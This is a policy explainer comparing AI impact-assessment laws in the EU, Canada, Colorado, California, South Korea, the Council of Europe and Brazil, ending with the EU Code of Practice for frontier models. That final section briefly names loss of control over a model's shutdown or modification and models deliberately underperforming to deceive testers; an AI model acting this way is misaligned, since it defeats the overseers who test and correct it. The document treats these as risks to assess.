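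In a May 2026 note for researchers seeking EU funding, Mantelero warns that assessors who look at other rights through a DPIA end up justifying their decision in data protection terms. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the note concludes this "largely obscures the rationale" of the assessment for those other rights. The council might show, for example, that it has a legal basis for using each applicant's employment history and keeps the data for only six months, but still not know whether the tool treats carers fairly.

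### The Commission's draft template

Article 27 requires the AI Office to produce a questionnaire for deployers. The Office published a draft on 16 November 2026 with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which has interviewed organisations about how they assess risks to these rights. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027.

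The draft's questions follow the structure of Article 27 and cover the six items in the table. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers need a FRIA, when they must carry it out, and how their duty relates to the provider's. That relationship matters because item (d) relies on the provider's information. If the software firm never tested its tool on people with career breaks, the council could complete every field and still miss the problem.

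The Commission also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. If there are too many volunteers, the AI Office may choose among them to get a mix of sectors, sizes and member states. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, unlike the EDPB's template for DPIAs, which is voluntary. The Commission plans to turn its own template into an online tool.

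A compulsory form would make FRIAs easier to compare, but it could also encourage box-ticking. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that reducing the FRIA to a checklist is tempting and dangerous. The quality of the answers will depend heavily on how deployers judge the seriousness of each risk, and Article 27 does not prescribe a method for doing so.

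### Rating risks right by right

Mantelero's note describes a method for assessing an AI system's effects on fundamental rights. Mantelero designed the method to align with the AI Act, but it is not official EU guidance. The assessor first identifies which rights the system could affect, using an annex that gives examples from 35 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The assessor then makes four judgments about each right, each on a four-level scale.

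| Judgment | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | Improbable | Possible | Probable | Highly probable |
| Exposure: how many of the people concerned it could reach | Few | Some | Most | Nearly all |
| Gravity of the harm | Minor | Moderate | Serious | Very serious or irreversible |
| Effort needed to repair it | Easy to overcome | Some difficulty | Serious difficulty | People may never overcome it |

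The assessor combines probability and exposure into likelihood, and gravity and effort into severity, then combines likelihood and severity into a level of risk for that right, again from low to very high. All of these combinations use tables of levels instead of arithmetic. Multiplying likelihood by severity, the usual formula in DPIAs, assumes that a score of 4 is twice a score of 2, and nobody can show that a "very high" interference with free speech is exactly twice a "medium" one.

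The city council might rate the risk to non-discrimination as high, the risk to data protection as low, and the risk to an applicant's ability to challenge the decision as medium. Mantelero doesn't allow the council to average these ratings, which would give a result of about medium and hide the high risk to non-discrimination. The council has to address that risk directly and cannot offset it with better data security. After choosing its safeguards, the council rates the risk to each right again to find the residual risk.

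In October 2026, the Catalan data protection authority released a free desktop tool for this kind of assessment. It rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

The method can assess deaths because the Charter protects the right to life, but its scales stop at "very high". A fault that could kill ten people and one that could kill a million may get the same ratings for gravity and effort to repair. Their exposure ratings will also match if each fault would reach nearly everyone in the group the assessor has chosen to consider. An assessor who wants to treat the second fault differently has to explain why in words.

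### Can anyone quantify a risk to a right?

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act allows these assessments to use numbers and still account for fundamental rights. The Act's definition of risk suggests a calculation, but it also has to cover harm to things such as dignity and a fair trial. Some legal scholars consider it contradictory to measure the value of a fundamental right, which Gasiola and colleagues dispute.

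One proposal is to read the Act in two steps. The first weighs the possible harm to rights against the system's purpose to estimate the risk without regulation. The second weighs how much a rule would reduce that risk against the burden on companies and regulators. The Act then prohibits systems with excessive risk, imposes requirements on high-risk ones and leaves the rest alone. Emotion recognition shows why purpose matters, since the Act bans it in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons.

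Putting numbers on probability is difficult because an assessor first has to decide which event the probability refers to. Suppose the hiring tool has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly rejecting any given applicant because of a disability. If 5,000 people apply in a year and the errors are independent, the council should expect five such rejections, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. Two assessors using the same data could therefore disagree, with one calling the probability low and the other very high. Mantelero's separate rating for exposure shows how many people are involved, but the assessor still has to choose which event to rate.

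If providers and deployers choose the method for calculating risk, they can pick one that puts their system in a lower category and avoid the requirements. Gasiola and colleagues call this abuse "risk hacking". The Commission has not presented a specific method, either in its original impact assessment for the Act or in its 2025 guidelines. Mantelero's scales don't prevent risk hacking, since an assessor who wants a "medium" rating can usually find a reason for one. A compulsory template could narrow the choice if it defined the event being assessed and the rating levels.

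The two approaches differ mainly over quantification. Mantelero excludes it, while Gasiola and colleagues would allow some kinds. But they read the Act as implying a "severity-first" approach and conclude that not every method of quantification is compatible with protecting fundamental rights. Under that approach, an assessor could not dismiss a grave harm just because it is improbable. This is directly relevant to catastrophic risks, although it is a scholarly interpretation and not a rule that deployers must follow.

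### What falls outside these duties

#### Critical infrastructure

AI safety components in traffic management, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity are high-risk, so their providers must follow Article 9. But the operators that use them do not have to carry out a FRIA. According to Recital 55, a failure of these systems could endanger people's lives and health "at large scale". The FRIA requirement therefore exempts the listed use with perhaps the clearest potential for mass harm.

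The exception is defensible because these are mainly safety risks, and an EU directive on critical entities already requires designated operators to assess threats to their services, from natural disasters to sabotage. A second study might add little except paperwork. The objection is that a power company planning for a blackout will not necessarily consider who loses heating first, or whether a system for rationing electricity treats poorer districts worse.

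#### Most private deployers

Most private employers, landlords and shops do not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). CECU reports that civil rights organisations and other experts are concerned that the requirement applies so narrowly. Being rejected for a job harms an applicant as much when the employer is a supermarket as when it is a council.

One defence of the limit is that people often cannot avoid public services, credit or insurance, while small firms would struggle with another assessment. This argument fits the two-step reading by Gasiola and colleagues, in which the Act weighs the protection of rights against the burden on business. The provider's duty under Article 9 also still covers the supermarket's tool, but the provider doesn't know how the supermarket's recruiters will use the ranking. The supermarket will normally need a DPIA, which in practice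 may be the only assessment of that use.

#### Systems that Article 6(3) filters out

A system with a use on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6(3) allows for this if the system:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
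- prepares for an assessment

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their performance at work. The hiring tool does this, so it stays high-risk. Software that only sorts incoming applications by file type could qualify.

The filter is meant to keep the requirements proportionate, since it would make little sense to impose all of them on a program that renames files in a court office. But the provider judges whether its own system is high-risk, and it benefits from concluding that the system is not, because Article 9 and the FRIA then no longer apply.

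The 2026 amendments also made it harder for outsiders to check a provider's judgment that its system is not high-risk. Providers must still register these systems in the EU database, but they no longer have to include a short summary of their reasons. The European Union justified the simpler registration as more proportionate. Providers must still keep documentation of their reasoning, which national authorities can request.

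#### Vehicles, aircraft and machinery

Article 9 does not apply directly to AI in cars, trains, ships or aircraft, which have their own safety laws. Legislators intend to add equivalent requirements to those laws over time. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group to avoid overlapping rules, and the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, with those requirements applying by August 2028. For some other products, the Commission can limit the provider's duties, including those under Article 9, where existing law gives equivalent protection.

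#### Military, national security and research uses

The Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. According to Recital 24, this is because national security is the responsibility of member states under the EU treaties, and because public international law is a more suitable framework for the use of force. If an agency later uses the same system for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use.

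The Act excludes military and national security systems, which include some of the most dangerous applications of AI, so a study of documents produced under Articles 9 and 27 will not cover them. Many states have a treaty duty to review whether new weapons are lawful, which partly fills the gap. That duty applies only to weapons, so it does not cover, for example, a system that an intelligence agency uses to choose whom to watch.

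The Act also exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as most research and testing before a product reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. These exemptions are meant to protect scientific freedom and avoid burdening work that may never lead to a product. This is sensible for ordinary software such as a hiring tool, which harms nobody until someone uses it on applicants. The case is weaker for a model that helps design dangerous biological agents, because an accident or theft at the laboratory could cause harm even if the model is never sold.

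Some of this research can still come under review if researchers apply for EU funding. Under a checklist in Mantelero's note, ethics reviewers should request a rights assessment if the funding application for an AI project lacks one.

### When the duties start

The duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk as regulated products or their safety components, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the standards and national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date would have raised costs too much.

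Sources give different dates for the regulation's adoption because it happened in stages. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its final position on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved the text on 29 June. The two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, which is its official date and the one in the European Union's legal database. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

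The delay also affects parts of the Act that the omnibus did not postpone. According to a working document from the Council of the EU, no AI system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, therefore has no practical effect for now.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider has put a high-risk system on the market by the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The cut-off applies to the type and model, not the individual copy. A firm that lawfully sells one copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same version afterwards, and a bank that buys it in 2029 may not need a FRIA. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

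## What algorithmic accountability laws elsewhere require

EU law largely lets the organisation doing the assessment choose how to rate risks. Canada's federal government gives every department the same questionnaire and formula, and the score determines which safeguards the department must adopt. In the United States, Colorado passed an impact assessment requirement for AI in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect, while California added one to its privacy regulations. The texts from South Korea, the Council of Europe and Brazil come closest to covering critical systems and harm to society.

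### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a binding internal rule for federal departments. The government launched it in 2019 and has required new systems to comply since April 2020. It is not a statute and does not bind private companies. The government also proposed a general AI law, but the bill died when parliament dissolved before the 2025 election (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, *Canada Trends and Developments*, 2026).

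The directive covers systems that make or support an administrative decision about a client, which is a decision that an official makes under statutory powers and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It therefore covers a tool that only gives an officer a recommendation, but not a research prototype.

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. It must publish the final results on the government's open data portal, while neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires publishing a whole assessment. It must then review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

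#### How the score works

The current version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions that add risk points, up to a maximum of 169, and 41 questions that add mitigation points, up to a maximum of 77. The last column shows invented scores for a case in which a federal department wants to use the hiring tool from the earlier examples.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Hiring tool |
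|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The raw score is 90 out of 169, or 53%, which puts the tool in Level III. The department then adds up its mitigation points for consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. It deducts 15% from the raw score only if it has earned at least 80% of the available points.

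The department needs 62 mitigation points, because 80% of 77 is 61.6. With 62, its score falls from 90 to 76.5, or 45%, and the tool drops to Level II. With 61, the tool stays in Level III. A human must make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II, so a single point could determine whether the department may let the tool reject applicants on its own.

The deduction lowers the level only for systems near a boundary. A system can drop from Level III to Level II if its raw score is no more than about 59%, and from Level IV to Level III if it is no more than about 88%. A system with every possible risk point would still be in Level IV after the deduction, at 85%. The safeguards that the directive then requires do not lower the level further, which only a new assessment can do.

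The formula's weighting makes it poor at detecting extreme harm. The data area is worth slightly more than the impact area, and the 20 impact questions have an average maximum of 2.6 points each. A system with the worst possible answers in the decision and impact areas and no points elsewhere would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which puts it in Level II. No real system would score zero in all the other areas, but the example shows that severe consequences alone cannot put a system in the top two levels.

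The second is the treatment of uncertainty. Assessors who do not know the answer to a question are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option. A department that has not investigated a risk can therefore get a lower rating than one that investigated it and found a problem.

The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the officials who run the tool call it a work in progress. They have changed its questions and scoring several times, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

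#### What each level requires

The table follows the draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). According to the government's *Progress on AI in government*, the amended directive dates from 24 June 2025.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely impact | Little or none, brief and easily reversible | Moderate, short-term and likely reversible | High, potentially ongoing and difficult to reverse | Very high, perpetual and irreversible |
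| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Analysis of effects on different population groups | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

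The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has the same rules on human decisions as the draft and requires the same approval at Levels III and IV. It also let departments publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts, but the draft dropped that option. Under the draft, a department must also tell clients at every level that it uses an automated system. From Level II upwards, it must give clients the reasons for denying them a benefit or service.

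Outside review is a strength compared with a DPIA or FRIA, neither of which requires an independent expert. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also recommends consulting affected groups where possible.

#### Society, rare events and critical systems

One of the directive's objectives is to reduce risks to "Canadian society", but the questionnaire hardly covers them. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) mentions society in a question about the system's expected benefits, while the questions about harm concern individuals, groups of clients, staff and ecosystems. The EDPB's template likewise has a place for collective benefits but none for collective harms.

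The harm questions are broader than the GDPR's in one respect, because several refer to "individuals" in general and not only to the people whose data the system uses. For a system that screens export permit applications, an assessor can consider both the exporter whose permit comes late and people abroad who might die if the system clears a shipment it should have stopped. The exporter's loss would go under economic interests and the deaths under health and well-being, each rated on a scale that ends at "very high impact".

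The questionnaire has no rating for probability. Assessors judge the impact a decision "could have", so they have no formal reason to discard a harm because it is unlikely, but nothing prompts them to look for unlikely harms. A question about malicious actors covers people who might exploit the system, for example to commit fraud, but not people who might use it to build something dangerous.

The directive mostly does not cover critical systems, since software that runs a dam or balances a power grid does not make administrative decisions about clients. Departments must still state whether they have a non-automated alternative in case a system is unavailable for a long time. The 2023 directive also separately required recovery and continuity plans at higher levels, but the 2024 draft removed this requirement.

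In a 2025 submission, *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the advocacy group AIGS Canada asked for mandatory safety cases and scenario planning, with safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. The government's summary of the 2025 amendments lists more transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, but not safety cases or scenario planning.

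There is a reasonable argument for leaving them out. The directive mostly covers decisions about benefits, visas and permits, and a safety case for each would cost a lot and rarely reveal a problem. The argument is weaker for the few systems that help decide who may own a gun or export sensitive goods.

### Colorado's repealed assessment

Colorado's 2024 act covered many of the private employers that the EU's FRIA leaves out. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about someone's education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The supermarket chain with the hiring tool would have needed an assessment. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt.

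Deployers had to repeat the assessment every year and, as HR Dive reported when the governor signed the act, within 90 days of a modification. It had to contain:

- the system's purpose, intended uses, deployment context and benefits
- an analysis of any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken against them
- the categories of data that went in, and the outputs
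- the categories of data the deployer used to customise the system, if any
- the metrics for its performance, and its known limitations
- transparency measures, such as telling people about the system
- monitoring and safeguards after deployment, including human oversight

Only the second item required the deployer to analyse harm, and only harm from discrimination. The supermarket would have had to check whether the tool marked down older applicants, but not to consider the harm from a tool that ranked everyone almost at random, although the performance metrics might have shown that fault. Nothing on the list concerned society as a whole or rare disasters, and the act's consequential decisions did not include the operation of critical infrastructure.

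The act never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, and the AI company x.AI challenged it in court. According to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026), a federal court blocked the act's enforcement on 27 April with a temporary restraining order.

#### What survives in the 2026 act

On 14 May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless x.AI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

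The Colorado General Assembly's statute *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* repeals and reenacts the whole part of the state code that contained the 2024 act. This removed the impact assessment requirement, which was in section 6-1-1703(3). Companies instead have duties of notice, documentation and record-keeping when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision, and consumers have new rights.

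Documentation does not replace an assessment, because a software firm can describe its tool's intended use and training data without anyone estimating whom the tool may hurt when a particular company uses it.

The Colorado Privacy Act's older assessment duty survives because it is in a different part of the code. The act requires a data protection assessment for processing with a heightened risk of harm, including some kinds of profiling, but it does not protect people as job applicants or employees. The supermarket may therefore still need an assessment under Colorado law if it profiles its customers, but not for its hiring tool.

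#### The arguments for and against

Business groups objected to the 2024 act's broad risk management duties and impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*. When he signed the act, Governor Polis warned of a complex compliance regime and a patchwork of state laws. On this view, a small firm that buys ordinary software should not have to write a yearly study of it, and existing laws already prohibit discrimination.

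Supporters of the 2024 act, including consumer and labour groups, argued that rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved in the decision, let alone whether it treated other people differently. Notices and appeals help someone who suspects a problem, but only the company can compare results across all applicants, and it might not do so unless the law requires it.

The new act relies more on liability after harm occurs. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it voids contract clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of the technology. A software firm therefore can't pass the cost of its own discrimination on to its customers, which gives it a reason to test its product. But liability gives a weaker incentive when the harm is spread thinly over many people or would exceed the company's assets. Damage from a catastrophe would exceed them, though neither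 version of the act was designed to prevent one.

### California's privacy risk assessments

California requires risk assessments under its privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Fasken (2025) reports that the board of the state's privacy agency voted in July 2025 to adopt regulations on risk assessments, automated decisions and cybersecurity audits. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. The CCPA applies to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data, and it protects job applicants and employees as well as customers.

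#### When a business needs one

A business must carry out a risk assessment if it:

- sells personal information or shares it for targeted advertising
- processes sensitive personal information, with exceptions for routine employment purposes
- uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision about someone's finances, housing, education, work or health care
- uses automated processing to infer traits, such as ability or reliability, from systematic observation of applicants, students or workers
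- infers such traits from someone's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic
- processes personal information that it intends to use to train technology for significant decisions, for recognising faces or emotions, or for verifying identity

Technology counts as automated decision-making only if it replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. To avoid this, a human must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the supermarket's recruiter reads every application and treats the ranking as one consideration, the third trigger does not apply. But if the recruiter reads only the top 30, the tool has arguably replaced the human decision for every applicant ranked lower.

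The sixth trigger was much wider in the agency's 2024 draft, which also covered training AI that could operate as a generative model, such as a large language model, or produce deepfakes. The agency dropped this wording after businesses and some politicians complained about the cost and scope of the rules. The wording would have made many developers of general-purpose models assess their training data, but only for risks to consumers' privacy, not for what the models could do.

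#### What it contains

The business must state its specific purpose, the categories of personal information, how it will collect and use them, how long it will keep them and roughly how many people are involved. For automated decisions, it must also describe the system's logic and output. It must set out the benefits, its safeguards and the negative effects on consumers' privacy, and record whether it will go ahead, who contributed to the assessment and who approved it.

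California's regulations use "privacy" in a broad sense. Their examples of negative effects include discrimination and economic, physical, reputational and psychological harm. These are all effects on consumers, whereas the benefits may go to the business, the consumer, other stakeholders or the public. The Canadian questionnaire and the EDPB's template have the same asymmetry.

The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing if the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits. This is closer to a decision rule than anything in the FRIA, but the business itself weighs the risks and benefits. The regulations contain no question about harm to society, very unlikely events or critical infrastructure. California covers catastrophes in a separate law on frontier models.

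#### Deadlines and filing

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| From 1 January 2026 | An assessment before a business starts any new activity that needs one |
| 1 January 2027 | Notices, opt-outs and access rights for automated significant decisions |
| 31 December 2027 | Assessments of activities that began before 2026 and are still going on |
| 1 April 2028 | The first filing with the agency, for assessments from 2026 and 2027 |
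| Each later 1 April | A filing for the previous year's assessments |

The business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

The filing gives the business's contact details, the period covered, the number of assessments by type of activity and the categories of personal information involved, but not the assessments themselves. An executive must attest to it under penalty of perjury. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full reports, which the business must then provide within 30 days. Regulators will know which companies claim to have done the assessments and can choose which ones to check. The public will learn very little from the filing, much less than from Canada's portal.

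### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A business that offers a product or service using "high-impact" AI must make an effort to assess its effects on fundamental rights beforehand, but there is no fine for skipping the assessment. Businesses also have a commercial incentive to do one, because public bodies that buy high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been assessed.

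In South Korea's rights assessment, the assessor identifies the people whose rights the system may affect, the rights at stake, and measures to prevent or repair the harm. The list of high-impact uses includes energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities as well as hiring and lending, so the assessment covers critical systems that the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) leaves out. An operator could still complete it without modelling a reactor accident, because the questions are about whose rights the AI affects, not how a plant could fail.

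Other duties are binding. Operators of high-impact AI must have a risk management plan and human oversight. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life if it was trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations and meets the government's other criteria. Of the act's requirements, this one is closest to catastrophic-risk assessment. Its computing threshold is ten times the EU AI Act's figure for systemic risk. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

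### The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its committee on AI adopted HUDERIA in November 2024 as guidance for assessing an AI system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method supports the Council's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and requires its parties to have some system for managing these risks. HUDERIA is not itself legally binding, and states may use another method.

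The Council of Europe's HUDERIA methodology for assessing AI systems has four parts. The assessor first looks for risk factors in the system's design and use, and decides whether a fuller assessment is worthwhile. The assessor then consults affected people, rates the possible impacts, and draws up a plan to reduce them. The ratings cover the scale of the harm, the number of people it reaches, and how reversible and probable it is.

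HUDERIA lets assessors record harm to society, which makes it the clearest exception to the criticism that rights-based assessments have no place for such harm. For example, an assessor examining a news recommendation system can list damage to public debate as an effect on democracy, without dividing it into losses for individual readers. HUDERIA also rates severity separately from likelihood, so a grave but unlikely harm stays visible. An earlier proposal for the method by the Alan Turing Institute had a "catastrophic" level of harm, which included deaths and the gravest damage to democratic society.

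Assessors can apply the method to critical systems because it is not limited to a list of uses. But its questions start from rights and institutions, so assessors would need other methods to estimate how likely a water network is to fail.

### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where it was still pending at the end of 2025. If the deputies amend it, the Senate has to consider the changes.

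In the Senate's version, the developer or deployer that puts a high-risk system on the market must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment and update it throughout the system's life. The assessor weighs risks and benefits to fundamental rights and describes the safeguards and how well they work. The conclusions are public, except for trade secrets. High-risk uses include hiring, health care, autonomous vehicles and safety systems for critical infrastructure such as water and electricity networks.

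The bill also has rules for general-purpose and generative systems that pose a systemic risk. Before release, their developers must test for reasonably foreseeable risks and document those they could not reduce, along with social and environmental effects. Brazil would therefore put both kinds of duty in one law. But the bill defines systemic risk by significant harm to individual and social rights, and sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. People could also disagree about whether an event that has never happened is "reasonably foreseeable".

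## What the laws on catastrophic AI risk require

The EU, California and New York all require developers of the most capable AI models to assess very large harms, but they define those harms differently. The EU's AI Act describes systemic risk in general terms and, like Brazil's bill, sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The two American states count only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. In all three places, whether the law covers a model depends largely on how much computing power its developer used to train it.

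### How the AI Act defines systemic risk

The definition in Article 3 has three elements, and a risk must meet all of them:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
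- It can spread at scale across the value chain, for example through the products that other firms build on the model.

The element on impact covers reasonably foreseeable harms, so a developer cannot dismiss a harm just because it has never happened. It also covers harm to society as such, which a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) has to break down into losses for individuals.

The element on capabilities is much narrower. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that it is unclear why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output should count as systemic only when the most advanced models cause it. They point out that research on systemic risk in finance focuses more on how failures spread between institutions than on the properties of any one institution. They also describe a type of systemic risk in which several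 models fail in the same way at once. The ten hiring tools that all reject the same people would be an example. Article 9 leaves that harm out, and the systemic-risk rules may too, because much simpler models could cause it.

The phrase "most advanced" also makes the definition shift over time. A model that can help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will be no safer in 2030, but by then its abilities may be ordinary. On a literal reading, its risk would then no longer count as systemic. A possible defense of the definition is that strict rules for one model would achieve little once many models have the same ability.

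### Which models the EU rules cover, and the four duties

Under Article 51, the rules apply to a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

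The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. The computing threshold therefore determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case, but not the model's final classification.

Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four duties:

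1. Test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
3. Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

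The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the practical detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those covered by Article 55, as the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

The Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing the Code does not guarantee compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only an official European standard can create a legal presumption that a provider complies, and the Commission has not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

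### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the chapter's text and a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. A signatory first writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. For each risk that it measures in tiers, the signatory must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. It then fully assesses each model before release.

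#### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four specified risks.

| Risk | What the signatory considers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to develop or increasing the damage they could do |
| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
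| Cyber offence | Whether the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers |

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. To do this, it lists possible risks, examines their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic.

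#### Writing scenarios and estimating the risk

For each risk, the signatory describes scenarios in which the risk might occur. A scenario for a cyberattack on hospitals could cover who the attackers are, what they can already do, which steps the model would perform for them and what might stop them. The signatory chooses how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

The developer of a frontier model must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The Code allows the estimate to be in numbers or words, and one of its examples is a grid entry that combines "unlikely" with "high". The developer can therefore rate a catastrophe on much the same kind of grid that an employer uses in a DPIA, but the four specified risks stay in the assessment however unlikely the developer thinks they are. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot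 yet fully assess.

#### Testing the model

A model can appear safe because testers did not try hard enough. The Code therefore requires signatories to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as relevant attackers could, for example by giving it tools or training it further. They must also minimise the chance that the model deceives them by deliberately performing badly. Testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is long enough for most tests.

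Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is as safe as one the signatory has already assessed or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. If the signatory found nobody, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. These rules require more outside scrutiny than a DPIA or a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) does, although the developer chooses the evaluators.

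#### Deciding what is acceptable

The signatory sets measurable risk tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and must include at least one that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that people might get around. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess it again. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes, the signatory repeats this process until every identified risk is acceptable.

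This rule is much stricter than Article 27, under which a deployer can describe a serious risk in its FRIA and deploy the system anyway. But the developer defines "acceptable". The Code sets no maximum probability for an event that could kill a million people. A developer could argue that a chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000 is acceptable, and the AI Office would have to argue that the justification was inadequate.

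#### Reporting on the model

The signatory sends the AI Office a model report by the day of release. It may take up to 15 more business days if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report. The full report contains:

- how the company built the model and expects people to use it
- why it considers the risks acceptable, and what would change its mind
- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
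- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators

The samples matter because a score alone doesn't show whether a model failed a task or refused to try. The signatory must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

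#### Reporting incidents

The deadline for an initial report depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. It applies even if the model contributed only indirectly.

| Incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
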